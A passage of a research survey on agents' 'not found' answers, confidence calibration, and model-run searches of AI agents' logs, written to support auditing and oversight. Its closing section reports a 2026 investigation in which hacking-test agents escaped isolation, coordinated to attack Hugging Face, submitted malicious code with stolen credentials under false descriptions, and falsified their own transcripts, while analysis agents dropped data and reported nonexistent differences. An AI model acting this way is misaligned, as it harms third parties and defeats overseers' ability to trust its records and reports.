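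False miss messages can reduce the number of correct answers. With the language-model detector, Haiku received at least one false message on 52% of the answerable HotpotQA questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 54.0% to 45.3%. Qwen3-32B received false messages on 34% of these questions, and its share fell from 32.0% to 24.0%. The paper warns that an agent loses the answer whenever it obeys a false message, but the measured loss was smaller than the number of false messages would imply. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B received false messages on 28% of the answerable questions and lost only about one percentage point. It would probably have got many of those questions wrong anyway. This detector also removed irrelevant passages from the results, which may have made up for some of the loss.

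False messages also make true ones less informative. On Natural Questions, a message from the relevance model with the 10% limit multiplies the odds that the answer is missing from the collection by about 5.6. A message from the language model multiplies them by only 2.2, although that model catches more missing answers. With either detector, getting no message is only weak evidence that the answer is present, since it divides the odds of a missing answer by less than two.

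### How training removes abstention

A reviewer can learn something about the collection from an agent's "unknown" only if the agent gives that answer more often when the evidence is missing. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) made this comparison with 1,114 questions that require combining several facts, using the same Wikipedia collection with a different search method and a limit of four searches. To delete the evidence, they hid the supporting passage, searched for the question, the answer and the passage itself, and hid any related passage that gave away the answer. They repeated these searches until no such passage appeared, and discarded questions for which this failed.

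They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and shifts towards the responses that earn more reward. They first used the standard exact-match reward, which gives 1 point if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. All the training questions were answerable, so abstaining never earned a point. Within 100 training steps, abstention on deleted-evidence questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% in three separate runs. The argument about right-or-wrong scoring predicts this drop, and the experiment measured it in the same model before and after training.

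Seven search agents trained and released by other teams each abstained on at most 0.2% of the deleted-evidence questions. Their training is only part of the reason, because their usual prompts don't offer abstention as an option. When Yang and colleagues gave Search-R1 a prompt that allowed abstention, it abstained on 36.6% of the questions when the evidence was deleted and 30.2% when it was intact, so an abstention raises the odds that the evidence is missing by a factor of only 1.2.

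Every model in this comparison abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often after the evidence was deleted. This small increase doesn't prove that the models ignored the evidence when they abstained. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered fewer than a fifth of the questions correctly even with the evidence intact, so it presumably often failed to find the supporting passage. "Unknown" is a sensible reply in that case, but it doesn't show whether the collection lacks the answer or the search missed it.

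### A penalty for wrong answers

EchoSpec is also the name of a training method that Yang and colleagues propose. The model first imitates successful searches and then trains by reinforcement learning on questions whose evidence is sometimes intact, altered or deleted. The reward is:

- 1 for a correct answer if the agent retrieved the supporting passage, or for abstaining when the evidence was deleted
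- α for a correct answer without the supporting passage
- 0 for abstaining when the collection contained the answer
- −λ for a wrong answer

If the evidence is intact and the agent has retrieved it, the penalty works like the confidence target of Kalai and colleagues, with the target at λ/(1 + λ). Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so the agent should answer if its chance of being right is above about 9%. If the agent hasn't retrieved the passage, the threshold rises to 29% with α at 0.25. An agent that suspects a deletion should be even more cautious, since abstaining might earn a full point.

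A common training method can cancel this penalty. GRPO scores a group of attempts at the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If the model abstains in three attempts, earning 0 each time, and answers wrongly in three others, earning −0.1 each time, the adjusted scores are +1 and −1. They would be the same with a penalty of 10. Under this method, the model soon abstained on 61% to 79% of the questions it could have answered. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation.

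This table compares abstention before and after training, using a prompt that allowed it.

| Model | Untrained, evidence deleted | Exact-match reward, evidence deleted | EchoSpec, evidence deleted | EchoSpec, evidence intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 52.5% | 25.0% |

EchoSpec training made Llama abstain far more often, but it made Qwen abstain less often. An abstention from the trained Llama doubles the odds that the evidence is missing, while one from Qwen multiplies them by about 1.4. The Llama figures come from a single training run.

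The gain comes with worse performance on answerable questions. In runs without the imitation stage, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention on deleted evidence from 31% to 45% but lowered accuracy on intact evidence from 24.7% to 20.9%. On seven ordinary question sets, Llama abstained on 33.7% of the questions after EchoSpec training. The version trained with the exact-match reward correctly answered about a fifth of the questions on which the EchoSpec version abstained.

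Even with λ at zero, the agents in those runs abstained far more often than under the exact-match reward, probably because some training questions had their evidence deleted and abstaining on them earned a point.

### A reward that depends on the question

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, also rewarded abstention, but varied the amount with the difficulty of the question. Their method, abstention-aware reinforcement learning, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for abstaining. Before this training, they estimate the model's probability p of answering each question correctly, counting anything below 5% as 5%. The starting value of r is:

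r = 1 − p^γ

The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. With γ at 1, the reward is 0.7 for abstaining and 0.3 on average for answering, so the model should abstain. With γ at 0.2, the reward for abstaining drops to 0.21, so the model should answer. The two rewards are equal at a 50% chance of being right when γ is 1, and at about 25% when γ is 0.2.

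During training, the method also compares how often the model abstains with how often it should, according to the estimates. It lowers r if the model abstains too much and raises it if the model abstains too little. Without such an adjustment, a model can learn to abstain on every question. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model from scratch with a fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining, it abstained on 99.9% of the questions and got none right.

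A model first trained on example searches was more stable. These are its average results on three question sets, converted to counts per 1,000 questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 12 | 436 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 239 | 273 |
| Varied by question, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 192 | 279 |

The variable reward prevented 157 wrong answers but also eliminated 23 correct ones. The fixed reward prevented slightly more wrong answers but eliminated 64 correct ones. For a model trained from scratch, the variable reward lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 45.9%.

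These were ordinary questions with their evidence intact, so the results don't show whether the agent detects missing evidence. It learns to abstain on questions it tends to get wrong, and those can be hard for reasons other than missing evidence. In Yang and colleagues' test, the released version of this agent never abstained on questions whose evidence had been deleted. However, almost 60% of the runs they examined ended with the agent attempting a fifth search, which the rules did not allow, and only 27% ended in a wrong guess.

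Zhang and colleagues also added unanswerable questions to the training set while keeping the standard reward. When these made up 30% of the set, a model trained from scratch abstained on 52% of the test questions, while one that had learned from example searches abstained on only 2%. Adding unanswerable questions to training therefore doesn't guarantee a useful level of abstention.

### When agents stop searching

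Giving an agent more searches can make it less likely to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable by nature, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. As the number of searches allowed to OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but it kept abstaining less often on unanswerable ones.

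Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered average abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of the drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell by only about 2.5 points.

The retrieved documents made a larger difference. Xie and colleagues used a language model to sort them into those that supported an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models abstained on 89% to 99% of the unanswerable questions when they had retrieved only documents indicating there was no answer, and on 16% to 20% when they had retrieved only documents supporting one. Some of this gap may come from the questions themselves, because searches on obviously unanswerable questions may also return more documents indicating there is no answer. Adding ten artificial documents of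 this kind for each question raised abstention by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search tool ranked them too low. Telling the models that they could abstain raised abstention by 10 points and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

GPT-4o-mini also abstained less often after a series of answerable questions than after a series of unanswerable ones. If a reviewer first asks an agent several questions whose answers are in the log, the agent may therefore be more likely to answer a later question whose answer is missing.

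Agents can also stop too soon. Yang and colleagues added eight reworded copies of a false claim to the collection and left the true evidence in place. Search-R1's average fell from 2.49 to 1.89 searches per question, because it tended to stop once a passage stated an answer. Across the models and agents they tested, the copies overturned 58% to 73% of previously correct answers. The three agents they examined more closely adopted the false claim in only 25% to 34% of the cases where the agents retrieved the true evidence.

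Something similar could happen in a log search. If hundreds of transcripts end with a summary saying the agent left its log intact, those summaries could fill the top results for a query about log edits. The searching agent might then stop before it reaches the one command that shows a log was edited.

### Acting when a record is missing

Some agents act on what they find, for example by closing an audit. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested agents in simulated workplaces where they could issue refunds, send documents or change records. In 175 cases, the right course was to complete an investigation and then do nothing. Depending on the model and the software running it, agents stopped before completing the investigation in 22% to 63% of runs. Although doing nothing was right, these agents had not established why, and a system that required proof of coverage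 would reject their conclusion.

In a smaller experiment, Lin and colleagues withheld one decisive record from 43 tasks that each called for a single action. Three agents, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, still acted in 23, 20 and 23 of them. Withholding the record lowered the share of tasks in which the agents acted by 37 to 45 percentage points. In 65 of the 66 runs that ended in an action, the agent had queried the tool affected by the missing record, although this doesn't prove that it noticed the gap.

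The researchers then added a warning to the system prompt that missing evidence does not imply safety. The agents acted in 21, 20 and 21 of the 43 tasks, changes too small to distinguish from chance. With so few tasks, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, but a reviewer shouldn't rely on such a warning alone.

A false assurance had a larger effect, unexpectedly making the agents act less often. When the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted in only 6, 10 and 6 tasks. The claim may have drawn their attention to the missing record, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

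## Measurements of models' confidence in negative answers

A reviewer who can't repeat a search might ask the model how confident it is in its "not found" answer. The model's stated confidence would help if it were well calibrated for such answers and tended to be lower when they were wrong than when they were right. Most studies of confidence combine all kinds of answers or use only answerable questions, so their results apply only indirectly to "not found" answers.

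### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure for a negative answer, such as "no agent edited its log," is to ask the model for one. This is called verbalized confidence.

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it generates text, and measure how often its answers agree. If four of five runs return "not found", the confidence is 80%.

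A third signal, P(True), is the probability a model assigns to "A" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is A (true) or B (false). Measuring it directly requires access to the model's output probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide, but researchers can estimate it by asking repeatedly and counting how often the model replies "A".

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text, to estimate the probability that an answer is right. Researchers train it on activations recorded for many answers that they know to be right or wrong. The method requires access to the model's internals.

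If retrieval misses the passage that shows an edit, none of these signals can reflect that passage. Repeated runs might fetch it if the model writes a different query each time.

### Scoring ten "not found" answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. It sorts N answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers n in its group:

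ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence in an answer and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

Here are ten invented answers, all of them "not found". Each is right if the thing really is absent.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
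| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.25, which divided by the ten answers gives a score of 0.225.

Suppose a second model gives each of the same ten answers with 60% confidence. Six of the ten are right, so its ECE is zero. But its confidence figures don't help a reviewer who has time to recheck only five answers choose which ones to recheck. Rechecking the first model's five less confident answers would find three of the four misses, while rechecking five of the second model's answers at random would find two on average. The Brier score reflects this difference slightly, and is 0.24 for the second model.

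*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.71 for the first model and 0.5, no better than chance, for the second.

Ten answers are far too few for a reliable measurement. One more miss among the five answers given at 90% confidence would triple the gap between confidence and accuracy in that group.

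### What an overall score can hide

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all with 90% confidence. It reports a match in 800 of them, of which 760 are right, and "not found" in the other 200, of which 140 are right. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the "not found" answers are right only 70% of the time, 20 points below the stated confidence.

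Scoring the two kinds of answer separately would expose the problem, but the result would still depend on how many of the test cases contained what the model was searching for. As calculated earlier, when a search with 80% recall and no false alarms finds nothing, the chance that the log contains an edit is 2.2% if one log in ten has one, and 16.7% if half do. A model that learns from mostly clean logs to report 98% confidence in its negative answers will therefore be overconfident on logs that a reviewer selected because they looked suspicious. Its negative answers there may be right only 83% of the time, even though it searches just as well.

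### Self-rated truth and its rivals

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues began this line of research in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by asking models whether their own proposed answers were true. Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that they found P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true, fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks.

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three of the signals on multiple-choice, factual and mathematical questions, using four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini. Average ECE was 0.311 for verbalized confidence, 0.296 for agreement among five samples and 0.218 for self-rated truth. Agreement ranked answers slightly better than self-rated truth, with an AUROC of 0.678 against 0.668. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of signal. Verbalized confidence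 had an ECE of 0.101 for o3-mini and 0.534 for Llama.

A model's confidence ratings can be biased towards its own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. A reviewer could try presenting "no agent edited its log" as a colleague's claim and asking the model how likely it is to be true. The study used multiple-choice questions, so the effect may differ for logs.

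Tran's study shows that the calibration of these signals can also move in different directions. Open models answered short factual questions and then received a user message that could ask for the answer again, agree with it or dispute it. The study measured P(True), verbalized confidence, a probe and sequence likelihood, which is based on the average probability of the words in the answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, a single message could lower the ECE of verbalized confidence, raise that of sequence likelihood and leave that of P(True) unchanged. A claim that a model became better calibrated therefore means little unless it specifies the signal.

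Tran trained a probe to distinguish right from wrong first answers, then left it unchanged for the rest of the conversation. Its reading still rose on almost all of the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong both at first and when asked again. It also rose when the model switched to the right answer. Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracked whether an answer persisted more than whether it was true. Results from Llama-3-8B gave the finding some support, but it didn't hold on new questions for four other models.

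Repeated requests corrected only two of the 81 errors, and a new chat corrected none. The usual request told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it was wrong, which may explain part of this result. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of the persistent errors but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed correct, so an abstention raised the odds of an error by a factor of only 1.5. Giving the model a retrieved sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors, compared with at most 12% for a sentence without it.

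If a log search behaves the same way, asking "Are you sure?" after a "not found" answer will rarely uncover a missed edit. Tran also describes an experiment by Kumaran in which a model's verbalized confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later commit to its answer than of whether the answer was right. High confidence in "not found" could likewise mean mainly that the model will stick to its reply.

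### Confidence that bunches at the top

The models tested in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reported 88% confidence on average and tended to round to the nearest 5%, as people do. Their confidence rose with accuracy overall, but they tended to be overconfident on a set of logic questions, which they answered correctly 58.6% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found that confidence clustered similarly in three small models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 50%, and confidence in wrong answers also clustered at high values. If a log-searching model reports 95% confidence for nearly every "not found" answer, no confidence threshold can separate the correct ones from the wrong ones.

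Training can bring a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy without making its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. One method uses the reward z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's confidence. The model earns a point for a right answer and loses the square of the gap between c and z. This training lowered Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) but didn't raise its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

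Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only from the confidence values it tries during training. If it almost never reports 30%, it gets almost no feedback about when 30% would have been right.

To address this, Wang and colleagues first train the model on examples with a wider range of confidence values. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for a right response and 30% for a wrong one. They report that this improved calibration and ranking when combined with five reinforcement-learning methods, and worked with more than one format for expressing confidence. Using it for log searches would require training examples of true and false "not found" answers,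 which planted facts could provide.

### Recalibrating on negatives

Recalibration adjusts a model's stated confidence afterwards without changing the model. Ding and colleagues used isotonic regression to cut the ECE from 0.618 to 0.029 on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts. This method fits a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy that never falls as confidence rises.

Recalibration would change 90% to 80% and 60% to 40% for the ten "not found" answers above. The ECE would drop to zero and the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.20. The ranking would stay the same, because answers with the same stated confidence get the same corrected figure. If a model always reports 95%, all its answers would get one corrected figure, so even a very low ECE after recalibration doesn't prove that the figures can be used to identify the wrong answers.

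The PopQA figures concern answers from memory, so they don't provide a correction for empty searches.

Pooling different kinds of answer can also leave some of them miscalibrated. In the example with 1,000 answers, a curve fitted to all of them would leave a confidence of 90% unchanged, because overall accuracy is 90%, and the "not found" answers would remain 20 points too confident. A separate curve for "not found" answers would lower their confidence to 70%.

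*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) reports a small test of a confidence model whose fitting data left out one kind of case. The system answers questions about company data, and its developers fitted the confidence model only to questions that had an answer. In the test, the system returned 37 answers. All 24 answers to answerable questions were right, but in the other 13 cases the system should have asked the user to clarify. The fitted model had an ECE of 0.337, worse than the 0.189 of the hand-written rule it was meant to replace. Its fitting data contained no answers that the system should have withheld. Similarly, data from reported matches alone can't be used to fit a correction for how often "not found" is wrong.

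The kind of negative example may also matter. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) varied the non-answering passages used to fit scores of whether a passage answers a question. It calibrated every version on the same labelled examples from SQuAD 2.0 and concluded that the choice of negatives still made a difference. For a reviewer of AI logs, clean logs with many harmless writes to log files would probably make better negative examples than clean logs with none.

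### Does more reasoning help?

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse at recognising when they couldn't answer. It lowered abstention on AbstentionBench by 24% on average, though it also made the models more accurate on answerable problems. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. Each pair shares its architecture and earlier training, so the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning training fairly well.

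Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how much s1.1 could reason before answering, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning raised its accuracy, but its abstention on unanswerable problems stayed level or fell. R1 Distill showed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The written reasoning often included uncertainty that the final answer left out, so a reviewer who can see the reasoning behind a "not found" answer should read it. However, counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions produced more false alarms.

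Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, classified responses as abstentions or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved the results of both kinds of model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for signs that reasoning models detect that a problem lacks a necessary condition but answer anyway. They used mathematics problems that other researchers had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information. The models sometimes invented the missing fact, and sometimes repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

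The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular attempts, the model correctly abstained at one of these points. It also did so in many attempts that would have ended in an invented answer. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models could often explain the flaw, but that question reveals that there is a flaw.

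Probes of the models' activations provided a second line of evidence. By the end of the reasoning, the probes could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy for most models. The activations therefore carry relevant information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it in choosing an answer. A probe might also pick up side effects of the way the problems were altered.

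Liu and colleagues used the internal signal to decide when to nudge a model towards abstaining. Each cell in the table below shows the result without their method, then with it.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Correct on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% / 61% | 62% / 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% / 74% | 70% / 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% / 74% | 70% / 68% |
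| Qwen3-8B | 47% / 75% | 61% / 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% / 78% | 67% / 65% |

The large gains with little loss of accuracy suggest that the models did not use information they had. A false "not found" in a long log may have a different cause. If the model never attended to the passage, or retrieval never fetched it, there may be no internal trace of the miss for a probe to detect.

The two Qwen3 models abstained more often than the R1-Distill models even without the method, so the weakness varies among reasoning models. The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and neither study establishes how the flagship models of 2026 would perform.

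*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined models' stated confidence on questions they got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Moving from low to high effort raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, the ECE equals the average confidence, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers.

*KalshiBench* (2025) tested newer models on 300 forecasting questions from a prediction market. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had the worst expected calibration error (ECE), 0.395, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best, 0.120. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 40%, the share of events that happened. The two models differ in much more than their reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

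### Adding a check on the evidence

A model's confidence may be more useful alongside a separate judgment of the evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, so sufficiency can be judged without knowing the right answer. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

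Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would be too strict, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some answers came from memory, and others from partial clues or a lucky guess at a yes/no question. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in a logistic regression, which has the form:

P(wrong) = σ(a + b × confidence + d × sufficient)

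Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the function σ converts the total to a probability. The weights a, b and d come from questions with known answers. The system answers only if the estimated risk is below a threshold that the user can adjust.

Combining the label with confidence usually gave more accurate answers than confidence alone at the same answer rate. On HotpotQA, the gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 27B when the system answered only the questions it was surest of, and exceeded 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. On Musique, another question set, the label got a weight of zero for Gemma, so it made no difference. The models date from 2024 and read at most 6,000 tokens of text per question.

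The sufficiency check must be changed before it can support a "no". To save computing time, Joren and colleagues had a smaller judge read the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens, and counted the whole text as sufficient if any one piece was. This rule doesn't work for negative answers, because a single piece of a log can prove that an agent made an edit but can't rule out edits in the other pieces. To certify a negative answer, the judge would have to establish that the search included every piece and that the pieces cover the whole question.

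*SURE-RAG* (2026) comes closer by treating sufficiency as a property of all the retrieved passages together. Models that judge sufficiency also make errors. On HotpotQA, the judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) accepted 6.44% of insufficient sets of passages and rejected 31.60% of sufficient ones. A verdict of "sufficient" therefore multiplies the odds that the passages are sufficient by about 10.6, while a verdict of "insufficient" divides those odds by only about 3.

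### Confidence as the text grows

Extra text can raise a model's confidence without improving its answers. In *NOVA* (2026), adding irrelevant passages to the right one increased average confidence and worsened calibration. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that models predicting the next piece of text gave higher probabilities to their top choice when inputs were longer, including when that choice was wrong.

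In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six flagship models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, with three attempts at each. The models had search tools and saw either only the documents they needed or the full collection. They had to give an answer, a list of the files that supported it and a confidence figure. The results below are for the two models that Sánchez presents as extremes, and count only answers with at least 90% confidence.

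| Model and documents | Answers | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, needed documents only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full collection | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, needed documents only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, full collection | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

Claude Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated when given only the needed documents and slightly overconfident when given the full collection. GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by a similar amount in both conditions.

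Running out of search budget was a better warning of error than GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence. With the full collection, the model gave about 25 of its 123 answers after using up its search budget, and only 44% of these were right, compared with 88% of the others. It stated a confidence below 90% only five times in all, so at least 20 of those 25 answers had 90% confidence or more. Harder questions probably both used up the budget and caused more errors, but a reviewer still has reason to trust a "not found" less when the search hit its limit, whatever the stated confidence.

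Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers that came with a confidence figure had one of 80% or higher. Sánchez, who works for a company in this field, found that the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong. A provisional correction lowered the share to about 50%. The study didn't score abstention or report confidence in negative answers separately.

RefusalBench comes closest to measuring models' confidence in negative answers. It found a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy for refusals than for answers, but it had no items on which "no" was justified. The literature seems to lack separate calibration figures for "not found" answers in texts of increasing length.

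Eliav's miss rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were at most about 2% at 64,000 tokens and about 25% at 512,000 in one layout. If half the questions concern absent facts, the model's "not found" is right about 98% of the time at the shorter length and 80% at the longer one, and a well-calibrated model's confidence would fall to match. The studies of extra text give some reason to fear that confidence rises instead, but they didn't measure negative answers. Neither the size nor the direction of the error in confidence is therefore known when a model searches a long log and finds nothing.

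## Case reports of language models searching AI agents' logs

Reviewers already use language models to search agents' logs. Two tools built for this are Docent, from the research lab Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which reads logs from Inspect, a program for testing models. Both tools have a model examine each transcript separately, so a "not found" for the whole log depends on combining many smaller answers.

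### Where a log-search tool can lose an edit

Suppose the reviewer uses Docent to look for agents that edited their own logs. The search has three steps:

1. A structured query, similar to a database query, selects transcripts by recorded details such as the agent's task or score.
2. A language model reads the selected transcripts and looks for the behaviour the reviewer described.
3. The reviewer receives the results and opens the transcripts to check them.

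With Inspect Scout, a reviewer chooses a set of transcripts and writes a question, such as "Did the agent edit its own log?" Scout asks a model the question once for each transcript and stores the answers for the reviewer to count or summarise.

Either search can lose an edit in at least four places.

| Stage | How an edit could disappear |
|---|---|
| Filtering | The query selects only failed runs, but the edit is in a successful one |
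| Truncation | The transcript is too long for the model, or the settings leave out the step with the edit |
| Judgment | The model sees the command but doesn't recognise the file as the agent's log |
| Summary | One transcript out of 1,000 gets a "yes", and the summary leaves it out |

These losses multiply. Suppose the filter keeps 90% of the transcripts with an edit, the relevant step reaches the model in 95% of those, the model identifies 80% of the edits that reach it, and the summary keeps 95% of the matches. Overall recall is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 65%, although a test of the model's judgment alone would show 80%. If there was a 10% chance that the log contained an edit, an empty result lowers that chance to 3.7%, rather than the 2.2% implied by 80% recall.

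The reviewer can check for some of these losses by counting how many transcripts exist, how many the filter selected, how many the model read to the end and how many model calls failed. Errors of judgment are harder to detect because someone has to know the right answers. Scout lets users compare a model's answers with human-assigned labels, but some of the labelled transcripts must contain edits, or a model that always answers "no" would agree with every label.

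A yes/no question also forces the model to choose even when it can't tell. Scout accepts other labels, so the reviewer can add "could not determine" and count those answers separately from "no".

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found a way to communicate with each other, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI-safety research group.

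The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. Nobody could have read all of this in the time available, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents look for patterns and pick out passages for people to read. They also ran sweeps, in which a model checked the transcripts for one kind of behaviour. OpenAI provided free use of the model, worth roughly $400,000.

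### How complete the transcripts were

The investigators relied on an earlier search by OpenAI to select the transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285 that contained signs of the intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196, which it found by searching the hacking-test transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the location of the main message board. This search would miss any agent that joined the attack without using that board.

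Wijk and colleagues also checked coverage starting from the board. They took a random sample of 100 messages and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity.

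Even if the investigators had traced every message in the sample, up to about 3% of the messages on the board could still have come from agents outside the set (with 95% confidence). The sample also covers only the main board. Agents exchanged some information elsewhere, but the investigators' scans suggested that this was a small minority of the communication.

### What the model-run searches missed

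Some agents had learned to make their transcripts show false outputs for certain commands. A sweep of all the transcripts found clear evidence of this in 96 of them, or about 7%. But the sweep missed several cases the investigators knew of, including one by the agent that founded the message board. They think it missed them mainly because the alterations were complex and hard for the model to follow, but gaps in the transcripts may also have contributed.

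The sweep therefore gives a lower limit on the number of altered transcripts. For the same reason, sweeps that found little or nothing call for caution. One of these looked for agents that reported the misconduct to a human or considered doing so. It returned ten hits, but only three to six were real, and in those the agents considered reporting it but did not.

The wording of a question could change the result considerably. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of deceiving the test's scoring program. The investigators think the model interpreted the later question too narrowly. If a rarer behaviour occurred in only a handful of cases, a similarly narrow reading could lead the model to miss them all and report "not found".

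Some of the scans covered only 10 to 30 of the first 285 transcripts. A sample that small can show that a behaviour is common, but not that it is absent. If only one of the 285 transcripts contained an event, a random sample of 30 would include it about 11% of the time.

The model could also find the right passage and misjudge it. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second GPT-5.6 Sol agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first may have made it sound too serious, because other agents had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. That tendency would produce false negatives in a search for deception, even if the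 model read every line.

Other errors came from the analysis itself. While preparing an early chart, one analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the agents had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

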